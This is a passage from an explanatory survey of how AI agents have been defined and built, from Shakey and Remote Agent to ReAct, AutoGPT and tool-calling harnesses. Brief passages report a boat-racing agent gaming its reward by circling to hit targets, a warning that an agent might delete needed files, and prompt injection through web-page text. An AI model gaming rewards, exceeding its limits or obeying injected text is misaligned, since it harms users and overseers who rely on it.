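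| Feature | How often definitions of AI agents include it |
|---|---|
| Objectives | All 18 sources |
| Outputs, usually actions | All 18 sources |
| Autonomy | Most definitions |
| Influence on the environment | Frequently |
| Adaptiveness | Frequently |
| Inference, or working out an output from the input | Frequently, but often only by implication |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources |

The definitions do agree, but the three most common features are so basic that a thermostat has them all. It has an objective, produces an output and works without supervision. The comparison also used categories that the OECD had written for AI systems in general. These categories were useful for checking whether people mention objectives, but revealed little about whether they think an agent must plan for days or work with other agents.

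The OECD separates two terms that many people use interchangeably. Its summary defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods. Such systems also handle more open-ended and less predictable environments, with minimal human supervision. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee had already made a similar distinction in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025). The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) adds the requirement of a central orchestrator, a component that directs the other agents.

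One practical reason to treat teams separately is that they can outperform single agents. Willison's collection includes an account from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describing a research system in which a lead agent plans a search and creates several helpers to carry out parts of it at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. But the teams also processed nearly four times as much text as single agents typically do, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

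Using several agents may be a better way to do a job, but it doesn't necessarily make the system a different kind of AI. The OECD's definition combines having several agents with working for a long time, pursuing a hard goal and needing little supervision, and these features don't always occur together. One agent may spend a whole day repairing a large program, while three may take ten seconds to choose a restaurant. The definition has no obvious name for the first case, and the second has enough agents but meets few of the other criteria.

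Nor is the OECD's "generally" a safe description of how researchers write. Several papers from 2026 define agentic AI without asking for a team:

- *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) requires a system to receive a goal instead of a specified task, choose its own tools, keep track of its progress over several steps, and deliver finished work without human intervention along the way.
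- *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about smaller companies, requires it to break a goal into steps, call tools and check intermediate results "within defined boundaries". It excludes chat interfaces that only answer questions.
- *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) stresses a high degree of autonomy, and the ability to formulate goals and make decisions in several steps over long periods.

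One agent could meet any of these definitions.

Counting agents is also difficult. In 1996 Franklin and Graesser described Sumpy, a program that looked after files on a computer. One part wandered through the file system, another compressed files, another made backups, and a fourth put the program to sleep when the machine was busy. Each part sensed and acted for itself, so they concluded that Sumpy was both an agent and a multi-agent system. Thirty years later, in another remark collected by Willison, Boris Mann wrote that saying you have "11 AI agents" is about as informative as saying you have 11 browser tabs.

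### Complaints about the words

Botti's objection that "agentic AI" renames existing research is strongest against the many-agents definition. In an example he takes from IBM, an agentic AI system helps a homeowner save energy by coordinating separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers in his field would call this a multi-agent system. He finds "multiagentic" even worse, since "multiagent" was already an adjective, and "agentic AI agents" is redundant.

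His complaint is also practical, since a developer who searches only for "agentic AI" may never find earlier solutions to the same problems. Early teams of language-model agents sometimes got stuck asking each other questions, and Botti thinks developers could understand many such problems using older work on coordination and game theory. Researchers on multi-agent systems had also learned that agents from different makers need common standards to work together, and a standards body for agents began work on communication protocols in 1996. Botti sees the many new toolkits for language-model agents running into the same difficulty.

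Botti acknowledges that large language models brought "a leap in capability". A typical older agent chose from a fixed library of plans that programmers had written, while a large language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the text or code to carry them out. He denies that this makes the system a new kind of thing, because it still perceives, decides and acts.

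This is a fair point about the broad definition, which does not allow for such a leap, but it is less damaging to the scales. OpenAI's measure of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality separately. A language-model agent can therefore be the same kind of thing as its predecessors and still score far higher on either scale. People who treat "agentic" as a matter of degree can accept most of Botti's history and still use the word.

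Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that "agent" now covers too much to be useful. He compares two papers from the same AI conference that both had the word in their titles. One used language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while the other used agents that learned by trial and reward to play games such as hide and seek. A test designed for one kind of agent would be of little use for evaluating the other. Bent also fears that confused definitions will reach policy, and mentions two terms from an advocacy group that policy writers have already cited: "agenticity", an idea borrowed from OpenAI, and "agentiality", the degree to which a system is authorised to represent its user.

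Bent proposes that a system must meet three requirements to count as an agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals that adapt to circumstances through multi-step planning, and keep an up-to-date representation of its surroundings between interactions. Basic chatbots and programs that only classify things don't meet these requirements. Bent rates systems that do as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and autonomy.

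For example, a standard robot vacuum cleaner meets the minimum standard. Bent rates its goals at the threshold level because it has one job and a few simple strategies, such as returning to its charger. Its autonomy and temporal coherence reach the intermediate level because it stores maps and its cleaning history. Learning is its weakest dimension, since it doesn't improve with experience. A plain thermostat would presumably fail the minimum standard because it has no plan or memory.

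The main argument for a scale with no minimum is Ng's, that strict boundaries might shut out valuable work. Bent acknowledges this but answers that the term is now so broad that it hinders discussion. Bent's own borderline cases, however, suggest that the minimum would be hard to apply. A language model with tools may or may not qualify, depending on how its developers connected the tools, and the same is true of a system that recommends films. Two systems with similar designs could therefore be classified differently. Bent also calls the new scale "agenticness", OpenAI's word, but gives it different dimensions, which adds another meaning to a vocabulary that already had too many. The most useful part of the proposal is Bent's request that researchers state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. They could do that without adopting the minimum or agreeing on what an agent is.

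### Tools in a loop

Programmers settled on a much shorter definition. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) wrote that "an LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had avoided the word "agent" for years. He once asked for definitions on Twitter, and a language model sorted the 211 he received into 13 groups. By September 2025, he felt that people who build these systems mostly meant the same thing by the word, and Anthropic was already using nearly the same wording as his definition.

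Willison's definition requires tools, a loop and a goal. It excludes a model that only writes replies, because it has no tools, and one that stops after a single tool call, because it has no loop. The goal determines when the loop ends. Willison deliberately left out who sets the goal, because one agent may set it for another. He also saw no need to mention memory, since the record of earlier steps already serves as short-term memory and a developer can add long-term memory as another tool.

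Willison's definition covers only agents built on large language models, so it can't be used to date the first AI agent. It also doesn't specify how well the agent must work or how closely a person must watch it, so an agent that asks permission before every tool call still qualifies. OpenAI usually defines an agent as a system that can do work for you independently. Willison found that definition too vague, but it does address independence, which his own leaves open.

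Different definitions explain at least one disagreement about when agents arrived. When Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade, he meant something like an employee or an intern, able to learn on the job and remember what it is told. Willison, who the day before had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, agreed that such replacements for people were not about to arrive, but replied that coding agents running tools in a loop were "here already".

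### Five systems, four answers

The table below shows how the definitions differ when applied to particular systems. Franklin and Graesser's version represents the broad definition, and the scores on the scales are rough judgements based on the characteristics listed by Chan and colleagues and by Shavit and colleagues.

| System | Broad definition | Matter of degree | "Agentic AI" as several co-ordinated agents | Tools in a loop |
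|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Almost none | No | No |
| Shakey, the 1960s robot | Agent | Some: it planned its own movements, but for a narrow range of goals | No, a single agent | No, it had no language model |
| ChatGPT in 2022 | Doubtful | Low: it could discuss almost anything but did nothing beyond replying | No | No, it had no tools |
| One coding agent in 2026 | Agent | High | No, a single agent | Yes |
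| A team of coding agents in 2026 | Several agents | High | Yes | Yes, each member |

It is doubtful whether ChatGPT is an agent under the broad definition because researchers of that period defined the term differently. ChatGPT takes in text and produces text, which is enough for Russell and Norvig if we count the person typing as its environment. Its replies also influence what it reads next, as Franklin and Graesser require. But they also wrote that an agent needs nobody else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output, and the first ChatGPT needed a person for both.

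The definitions are harder to reconcile for a single coding agent. If a developer gives it a bug to fix in the morning and gets back a tested fix in the evening, the agent is clearly agentic AI on OpenAI's scale but only an AI agent under the OECD's definition. The OECD classification might even change during the task. Willison found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a tool call to hand some of its research to a "sub-agent". There are then two co-ordinated agents, though the developer has asked for nothing new and may not notice.

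The definitions also lead to different starting dates. The broad one includes Shakey, so it puts the first agentic systems in the 1960s or earlier. Under Willison's, there were none until language models had tools to run. The OECD's wording of the many-agents definition doesn't require a language model, so a team of software agents from the 1990s would qualify if it could pursue a complex objective for long enough, in an unpredictable enough setting, without much help.

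## Agents built before language models

Well before ChatGPT, several agents worked out their own steps and carried them out without anyone approving each one. Shakey did this in a laboratory around 1970, and NASA's Remote Agent did it aboard a spacecraft in 1999. Both were classical agents, meaning they had no large language model and relied on hand-written rules, planning, or learning by trial and reward. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the people who built them. Their reports support an early date for agentic AI in some respects but also show how much the builders had to prepare.

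### Shakey

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera on top. The Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, worked on it from 1966 to 1972. The project aimed to build a machine that could function independently in realistic environments and solve "incompletely specified problems", according to its first report, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). Chan and colleagues later called this underspecification. The institute finished one version in 1969 and a much more capable one, with a bigger computer, in 1971.

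The later version sensed its surroundings with the camera, a rangefinder that measured distances, and "cat-whiskers" that registered collisions. It sent the readings by radio to the computer, which was in a separate room. Computer vision was so primitive that the researchers adapted the building to the robot. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, describes half a dozen rooms of large geometric blocks, painted so that the camera could pick out their edges. The researchers first used black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the rangefinder, so they switched to red.

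Shakey's computer kept a map, mostly a list of logical statements, such as that a certain box was in a certain room or that a door was clear. For one set of experiments, the list began with 170 statements. They included an estimate of the possible error in Shakey's recorded position. This estimate grew with every movement, and when it became too large, a vision program took a picture of a doorjamb or other landmark and corrected the position.

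A person typed a task in English, and a program translated it into a statement that the robot had to make true. The planning program, STRIPS, then looked for a sequence of actions that would do so. Its description of each action listed the conditions the action required, the statements it made false and the statements it made true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give a small example in which the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal:

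1. The map contains no box in room 1, so the robot has something to do.
2. Pushing the box through the door from room 2 would put it in room 1, but the robot must be in room 2 to push it.
3. Going through the door would put the robot in room 2, and it can do that from where it is.

The plan is therefore to go through the door and push the box back.

Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and monitored the results. After each action, it searched backwards from the goal for the latest step from which the rest of the plan would still work. This let it repeat an action that had failed, or skip steps if the robot was closer to the goal than expected. Stored plans had blanks in place of particular rooms and boxes, and PLANEX could fill them in differently if something went wrong. If that didn't help, STRIPS made a new plan.

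One report that Nilsson reprints describes a test of all this. Someone types an instruction for Shakey to block the door between the clock room and the computer room with a particular box. Shakey sets off through the "mystery room", whose contents are missing from its map, and its camera shows an unexpected box in front of the door to the clock room. The vision program adds the box to the map, and PLANEX fills in the blanks in the plan with a route through the computer room. Shakey enters the clock room from there, fetches the box it needs and blocks the door it came through.

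This was a plan for a test, with the results the researchers expected. In the original report, *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues call these "experiments now being planned". But Nilsson confirms that Shakey could perform tasks that required planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects, and the team filmed it at work. Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, remembers the robot in the film as slow and laborious, and doubts that it travelled a kilometre in total. Hart, one of its builders, writes that its abilities fell short of the project's early aims. Life magazine had nonetheless described it in 1970 as a machine "with a mind of its own".

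### Beliefs, desires and intentions

STRIPS could plan slowly because little changed in Shakey's rooms in the meantime. A program at a busy airport has to find the balance that Wooldridge described between sticking to a plan and responding to changes. The belief–desire–intention (BDI) design was an influential way to find that balance. An agent's beliefs are its record of the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are the outcomes it should bring about, which may conflict. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to, and this commitment limits which alternatives it considers.

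Rao and Georgeff (1995) described a practical program for running such an agent as a repeating cycle. Suppose the agent has to get the traveller to Lyon airport by half past eight, and would prefer to do it cheaply. Its programmers have given it two plans, one for taking the train and one for taking a taxi. It goes through the following steps:

1. It reads any new events and updates its beliefs. It is now seven o'clock, and both trains and taxis are running.
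2. It lists the plans that its beliefs allow, in this case both.
3. It chooses the train because it is cheaper, and adopts that plan as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step of the plan, which is to buy a ticket.
5. It checks for news, drops any intention that it has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts again.

If the agent now learns that a slightly later train costs a euro less, it keeps its intention. If the railway cancels all the trains, it drops the intention but still has the desire to reach the airport, so on the next cycle it adopts the taxi plan. If the taxi drivers are on strike too, the agent has no plan left to try, and unlike STRIPS it cannot put together a new one.

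Rao and Georgeff applied the design to air traffic in a system called OASIS, which was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and the system advised human controllers on the order and timing of landings. OASIS fits much of what the OECD means by agentic AI, because it was a team of co-ordinated agents in a changeable setting. The OECD's meaning also includes minimal supervision, but OASIS did not operate that way, since the controllers still decided what to tell the pilots.

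### Software agents for email and the internet

In 1994, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described an email agent that learned by watching its user. It recorded what the user did with each message and predicted that the user would treat similar messages the same way, so it mainly repeated the user's earlier choices. The user set two confidence levels. Above the "tell-me" level the agent suggested an action, and above the higher "do-it" level it acted without asking. Users could set these levels to approve every action themselves or to let the agent file most of the mail.

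The Internet Softbot, built by Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington, was closer to Shakey. Its user stated a goal, such as sending budget memos to a colleague called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, and the softbot worked out how to find his address and send him the files. Its actions were computer commands and internet services, which the programmers described by their conditions and effects, much as in STRIPS. If one address directory was unavailable, it could try another.

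In 1994, Weld and Etzioni also warned of a danger in letting a program choose its own means. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete files its owner needed. They suggested giving such an agent a list of conditions it must not disturb, and others it must restore when it has finished.

### Remote Agent

Spacecraft controllers traditionally send up detailed lists of timed commands. Remote Agent, software from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), took goals instead. NASA tested it on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to try out new technologies. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the mission profile contained only two goals: to spend an hour each day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most twelve hours.

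For the first goal, the planner inferred from its model of the spacecraft that it needed pictures of asteroids. It got suitable targets from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns that would point the camera. The executive, the software that carried out plans, broke each activity into commands. A program called Livingstone compared the sensor readings with its own model of the spacecraft to detect faults, and suggested repairs. If no repair could save the plan, the planner made another. Each plan contained only 15 to 25 executable activities but took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, using a quarter of a slow processor's capacity.

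*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the first run, which began at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May 1999. The developers soon became worried because the planner was searching for a plan differently from how it had in rehearsals. The asteroid file on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. The team then simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, and the software made a new plan with the camera running. It turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, took pictures while nobody on Earth could communicate with it, and then started the engine.

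At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the software had failed to turn the engine off. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The team stopped the experiment and found the programming error by late afternoon. They wrote a fix, but the mission's managers refused to send it to the spacecraft because it needed more testing.

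The team instead designed a six-hour test overnight and ran it on Friday with the error still in place. The software handled three more simulated faults, in an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster. There was also one real fault: a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong record of the engine's state, but did no damage. According to the team, the two runs together met all the experiment's objectives.

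Remote Agent worked normally for less than twenty hours at a stretch. JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the running time as 29 hours plus six, but the 29 hours, counted from Monday morning, run until about four on Tuesday afternoon and include some nine hours after the team noticed the fault. According to Nayak and colleagues, people diagnosed the fault and designed the new test. The press release credits Remote Agent with providing "all the clues" to its own failure, and its records did help with the diagnosis.

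Nobody approved the plans one by one, but the team monitored the experiment around the clock and could disable the software with a single command. They had also done much of the supervision in advance. Engineers reviewed records of simulated runs, and the team designed the first run to avoid combinations of events that were known to make the planner fail. When the mission's managers decided that the camera must stay on, the team left the simulated switch fault in place throughout that run so that the software could not turn the camera off.

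### Agents trained by reward

The programmers of Shakey and Remote Agent had to describe what each action would do. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it can expect. Programmers define the reward and the available actions, and the agent learns when to take each action.

AlphaGo, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go partly in this way. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. Versions of the network then played each other, with a reward of plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, and training made the winner's moves more likely. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to find promising moves and the second to help evaluate the positions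 they led to.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that it estimated a human would play about one time in ten thousand. Some commentators took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo also made apparently wasteful moves when it was ahead, because its reward depended only on winning, not on the margin.

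AlphaGo thus pursued a win in ways its developers would not have chosen, and nobody approved its moves, though a DeepMind employee placed the stones on the board. Most goals are harder to turn into a reward than winning at Go, which has fixed rules, no hidden information and an undisputed winner. Later in 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game whose score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players on average without finishing the race.

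### Siri and other voice assistants

Siri, which Apple added to the iPhone in 2011, grew out of a project at SRI, which had also built Shakey. The project's aim was to build an office assistant that could learn. People called such assistants agents because they took requests in ordinary language and acted on the user's behalf, and some of their designers came from research on agents.

Mostly, however, Siri matched requests to functions that programmers had already written. If someone said "wake me at seven", the software turned the speech into text, classified it as a request for an alarm, extracted the time and called the alarm function. If someone asked to be woken in time for the first train to Paris, Siri would have had to look up the train, allow for the journey to the station and then set the alarm. It could not combine those steps unless programmers had provided for that combination.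 It could link some services, such as finding a restaurant and booking a table, but only in sequences that programmers had set up in advance. Amazon's Alexa worked in much the same way, with outside companies adding "skills" for particular jobs.

### What was already old

The table compares these systems by what they left for people to do.

| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the steps | Did a person approve them? | Range of tasks |
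|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, 1971 | The person typing the task | The software, from prepared actions | No | Moving between a few rooms and pushing blocks |
| Maes's email agent, 1994 | The user, by example | The software, from the user's past choices | Depended on the user's settings | Handling email |
| Internet Softbot, 1994 | The user | The software, from prepared actions | Not each step | Finding and sending information online |
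| OASIS, 1995 | Its developers | The software, from prepared plans | Yes, controllers could reject its advice | Aircraft arriving at an airport |
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Mission staff | The software, using models of the spacecraft | No, but people monitored it and could stop it | Navigation pictures, engine use and faults on one spacecraft |
| Siri, 2011 | The user | Mostly its programmers | Sometimes, as before sending a message | Many simple requests |
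| AlphaGo, 2016 | Its developers, through the reward | The software, after training | No | Go |

This record supports Botti's claim that agentic AI is an old design. Shakey received a goal, planned, acted, checked the results and could change its plan, and Remote Agent did the same millions of miles from Earth. Kuipers and colleagues link the two because Remote Agent's software had layers like Shakey's. Dating the first agents to language models running in loops would require a reason to exclude these earlier systems.

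Software also acted with minimal human involvement before language models, but it can do so without planning anything. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost money on trades its software made unattended.

The case for an early date is much weaker for range of tasks. Remote Agent would score well for independent execution on OpenAI's scale of agenticness, but it pursued few kinds of goal in a setting its engineers had modelled in detail. Siri accepted far more kinds of request but had little freedom in how to carry them out. None of the systems in the table combined a wide range of tasks with much freedom in how to do them.

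The planning methods could be applied to other tasks. STRIPS could plan with any actions described in the right form, and Bernard and colleagues state that other missions could use Remote Agent's reasoning programs unchanged. But each mission would need new models of its spacecraft, which took experts a great deal of work to write. Remote Agent cost about eight million dollars in total, including its early demonstrations. The expense may help explain why the design did not spread steadily after Shakey. Feigenbaum said in 2015 that most robots in laboratories and companies still lacked the AI capabilities that Shakey had in the 1970s.

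Defenders of the early date could correctly point out that developers also have to prepare today's agents, by connecting and describing their tools. But a language model already contains rough knowledge of many subjects. Shakey, by contrast, needed a map that specified which boxes it could push, and engineers would have had to write models of airlines, hotels and the traveller's calendar before Remote Agent could book a trip.

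## How language models were made into agents

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same language model. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *ReAct* with PaLM, a language model from Google. PaLM answered questions from memory in a single reply when given one kind of prompt. With a different prompt and software to carry out its requests, it looked up answers on Wikipedia and picked out products in a simulated online shop.

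*Emergence of Agentic AI* presents generative AI, AI agents and agentic AI as successive stages, and describes generative AI as producing one output and then stopping. This is a fair description of a single reply, but it is about how people use a model, since the same model can both write a poem and run inside an agent.

### The loop around the model

In outline, the harness of a language-model agent runs this program:

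```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output is a final answer:
        show it to the user and stop
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(tool call)
        add result to history
    if the step limit is reached:
        stop
```

A plain chatbot calls the model once, shows the reply and waits for the user's next message. The model retains nothing between calls in either a chatbot or an agent, so an agent's harness has to send it the history again with every call.

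Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon types: "If my flight tonight is more than two hours late, let the hotel know." A chatbot without tools can't see the flight or contact the hotel. It explains how to check the airline's website and offers a draft email with a blank for the new arrival time. The agent goes round the loop five times:

| Pass | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
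| 1 | A request to search the calendar for tonight's flight | Adds the flight number to the history |
| 2 | A request for that flight's status | Adds the new arrival time, 12.15 a.m., three hours late |
| 3 | A request to search the traveller's email for the hotel booking | Adds the confirmation, which gives the hotel's address and mentions that reception closes at midnight |
| 4 | An email telling the hotel about the delay and asking how to get in after midnight | Sends it and adds a note that it did so |
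| 5 | A final answer explaining the delay and the email | Shows the answer to the traveller and stops |

The model wrote the question about getting in after midnight because the confirmation was in its history by then. No programmer had told the agent to ask it. If the flight had been on time, the agent would have stopped after checking the flight's status.

### The parts and their dates

Developers added the parts of this design one at a time.

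| Date | System or feature | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Web browsing, one command at a time |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Written reasoning between actions |
| February 2023 | Toolformer | Learning from ordinary text when a tool would help |
| March and April 2023 | AutoGPT and BabyAGI | Task lists that the model writes for itself |
| June 2023 | OpenAI's function calling | A standard format for tool calls |
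| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Control of a screen, mouse and keyboard |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | A shared way to connect tools |

Some histories say that research on language-model agents began in 2018, but the sources cited for this don't support it. IBM dates the language models BERT and GPT to 2018 and adds that they "were not themselves agents". Newsday doesn't mention the year.

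*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) cites papers from 2017 and 2018 on training programs to operate web browsers. Those programs learned by imitation and by trial and reward, without a large language model. The earliest work on language models choosing actions that Yao and colleagues list dates from 2020. Somebody may have tried it sooner, but the evidence supports 2020 better than 2018 as the starting date for language models used this way.

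### Browsing, reasoning and learning to use tools

WebGPT answered questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. It had to reply with a command from a short list, which included searching, following a link, scrolling and saving a quotation. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of its earlier actions. Browsing ended when the model gave a command to stop or reached a limit. The model then wrote an answer from its saved quotations.

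The underlying model, GPT-3, couldn't use these commands without further training, so Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. WebGPT had tools, a loop and a goal, which is all that Willison's definition of an agent requires. It appeared almost a year before ChatGPT made chatting with language models common.

WebGPT wrote only commands while browsing. In ReAct, Yao and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning as well. In their notation, an agent picks each action from a set *A*, based on a context that contains everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text. A piece of text from *L*, which they call a thought, is added to the context but changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no result. If a search finds nothing, for example, the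 model might write that the page probably has a different title, which makes a better search more likely on the next step.

Yao and colleagues compared prompts that contained such thoughts with otherwise identical prompts that didn't. In a text game about household chores, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused the improvement. It found that the gains came from the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the new task, and that changes as trivial as using synonyms could disrupt the results. These findings are a good reason to doubt that ReAct made models better at planning. They don't change when the loop first appeared, since WebGPT had already used one without written reasoning.

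Both systems needed people to show the model how to use its tools. At Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed only a handful of examples for each tool, and the model did the rest:

1. The model went through a large collection of ordinary text and inserted tool calls where they might help. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 people passing a test, for instance, it might call a calculator just before the percentage.
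2. The software ran all these calls.
3. It kept a call only if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ was at least a chosen threshold. *L*⁺ is the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has the call and its result, and *L*⁻ is its error without the result.
4. The researchers trained the model on the text with the surviving calls.

When the trained model wrote a tool call, the software paused the model, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. With tools switched off, the model filled in missing facts about as well as versions that had never learned to use tools, so its advantage came from the tools.

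WebGPT could decide when to search before Toolformer, which IBM describes as the first language model that could choose for itself when and how to call tools. Schick and colleagues make the narrower claim that earlier methods needed a lot of human labelling or worked only for particular tasks. In their tests, they limited Toolformer to one tool call per input in case it kept calling tools without producing an answer. Toolformer had learned to use tools but had no loop, so it wasn't an agent in Willison's sense.

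### AutoGPT and why it got stuck

According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to work on a whole project. Its download page on PyPI, *Auto-GPT*, said it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, explains how it worked. Suppose the goal was a report on the market for waterproof headphones:

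1. The program wrote a prompt in three parts: standing instructions, a summary of its past actions, and a request to choose the next one. At the start, the summary read only "I was created".
2. GPT-4 replied with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own behaviour, a message for the user and an action, such as searching for headphone reviews.
3. The user approved the action, unless they had turned on "continuous mode". Soter, a newsletter writer, told readers that this mode could run forever, "or at least until your computer gives up".
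4. The program carried out the action, saved the result and returned to the first step.

BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, kept a to-do list. One prompt had the model carry out the first task, another had it add tasks based on the result, and a third had it reorder the list. A person still chose the overall goal, and the model itself did not change. IBM writes that such programs could generate goals and learn from the outcomes without human intervention, but this "learning" consisted of saving notes.

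AutoGPT soon became known for repeating the same steps without making progress. Most accounts come from users, so it's hard to say how often this happened, but several features of the design made it likely.

One reason agents repeated failed steps was the way language models continue text. Yao and colleagues had already seen ReAct get stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They suspected this was because their software always took the most likely next word. If the history contains the same failed search three times, a fourth attempt can easily be the most likely continuation.

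AutoGPT's summary of past actions could also leave out important details. If the summary didn't record that a shop's website listed no prices, the program might go back to look for them. The self-criticism did little to help, because the same model wrote it from the same summary.

A market report also has no obvious end point, and the program had no way to check whether the report was right. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* argues that agents need "ground truth" from their surroundings at every step, such as the result of running code. Without it, mistakes build up. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting twenty in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, and even AutoGPT corrected some, but it shows why long projects suffered most.

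### Function calls, screens and a common plug

AutoGPT depended on GPT-4 replying in the requested format, and a badly formed reply could stop the program. In June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which made such failures less common. OpenAI had trained its models to write tool calls in a standard data format, based on a list of functions supplied by the developer.

Function calling only helps when somebody has written a function, but Anthropic's computer use feature lets an agent use programs designed only for people. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an instruction, such as to click at a certain point or type some text. The harness carries out the instruction and sends back a new picture. Willison noted that the feature was quickly compromised by prompt injection, in which text on a web page causes the model to follow an attacker's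 instructions. He described OpenAI's similar product, Operator, as "understandably cautious" because it often asked users for confirmation.

People disagree about how much computer use matters. Karpathy included poor computer use among his reasons for saying that agents didn't work. Von Csefalvay replied that there is nothing essentially agentic about using a computer. By Willison's definition he is right, since a screen is just another tool. But a lot of everyday software can only be used through a screen, so an agent that can't use one can do far fewer jobs.

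The Model Context Protocol, also from Anthropic, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Connecting ten agents to fifty services might take up to 500 separate connections without a standard, but with one, each agent and service only has to add support once, for a total of sixty implementations. The protocol gives agents access to many more tools and services, though it doesn't make them more autonomous. According to Willison, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral all added support for it to their developer services within eight days in May 2025. Darous calls it the dominant standard and says the French state's digital directorate is testing it on the national open data site.

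### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's guide divides systems that combine language models with tools into workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison complained in December 2024 that most people assume everyone else shares their definition of an agent, and he praised the guide for giving a clear definition and keeping to it.

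A programmer could handle the message to the Lisbon hotel with a workflow. The code checks the flight at nine in the evening. If it is more than two hours late, a language model drafts an email and the code sends it to a stored address. The workflow is cheap to run and predictable, and the traveller may never notice the difference from an agent. But if the hotel accepts messages only through its website, the workflow fails, whereas an agent could try the website.

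Anthropic describes five common workflows:

- In prompt chaining, each call to a model works on the output of the last, as when one call writes an advertisement and the next translates it.
- In routing, a model sorts requests, sending refunds to one process and technical questions to another.
- In parallelization, several calls run at once, either on different parts of a job or on the same part so that the code can compare the answers.
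- In an orchestrator–workers design, a central model divides up the job, gives the parts to other models and combines their results.
- In an evaluator–optimizer design, one model criticises another's drafts until they are good enough.

The orchestrator–workers design is hard to classify. The programmer decides that a task will be split into subtasks, but the central model chooses them. Anthropic still calls this a workflow rather than an agent, while *Emergence of Agentic AI* treats a central orchestrator directing other agents as a defining feature of agentic AI.

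Anthropic uses "agentic systems" to cover both workflows and agents, much as Ng does. It advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to save agents for jobs whose steps nobody can predict, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. Von Csefalvay complains that much of early agentic AI consists of simple decision charts with language models in the boxes. If he is right, many of the systems called agentic in 2024 and 2025 followed paths that programmers had set in advance.

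### Training on whole tasks

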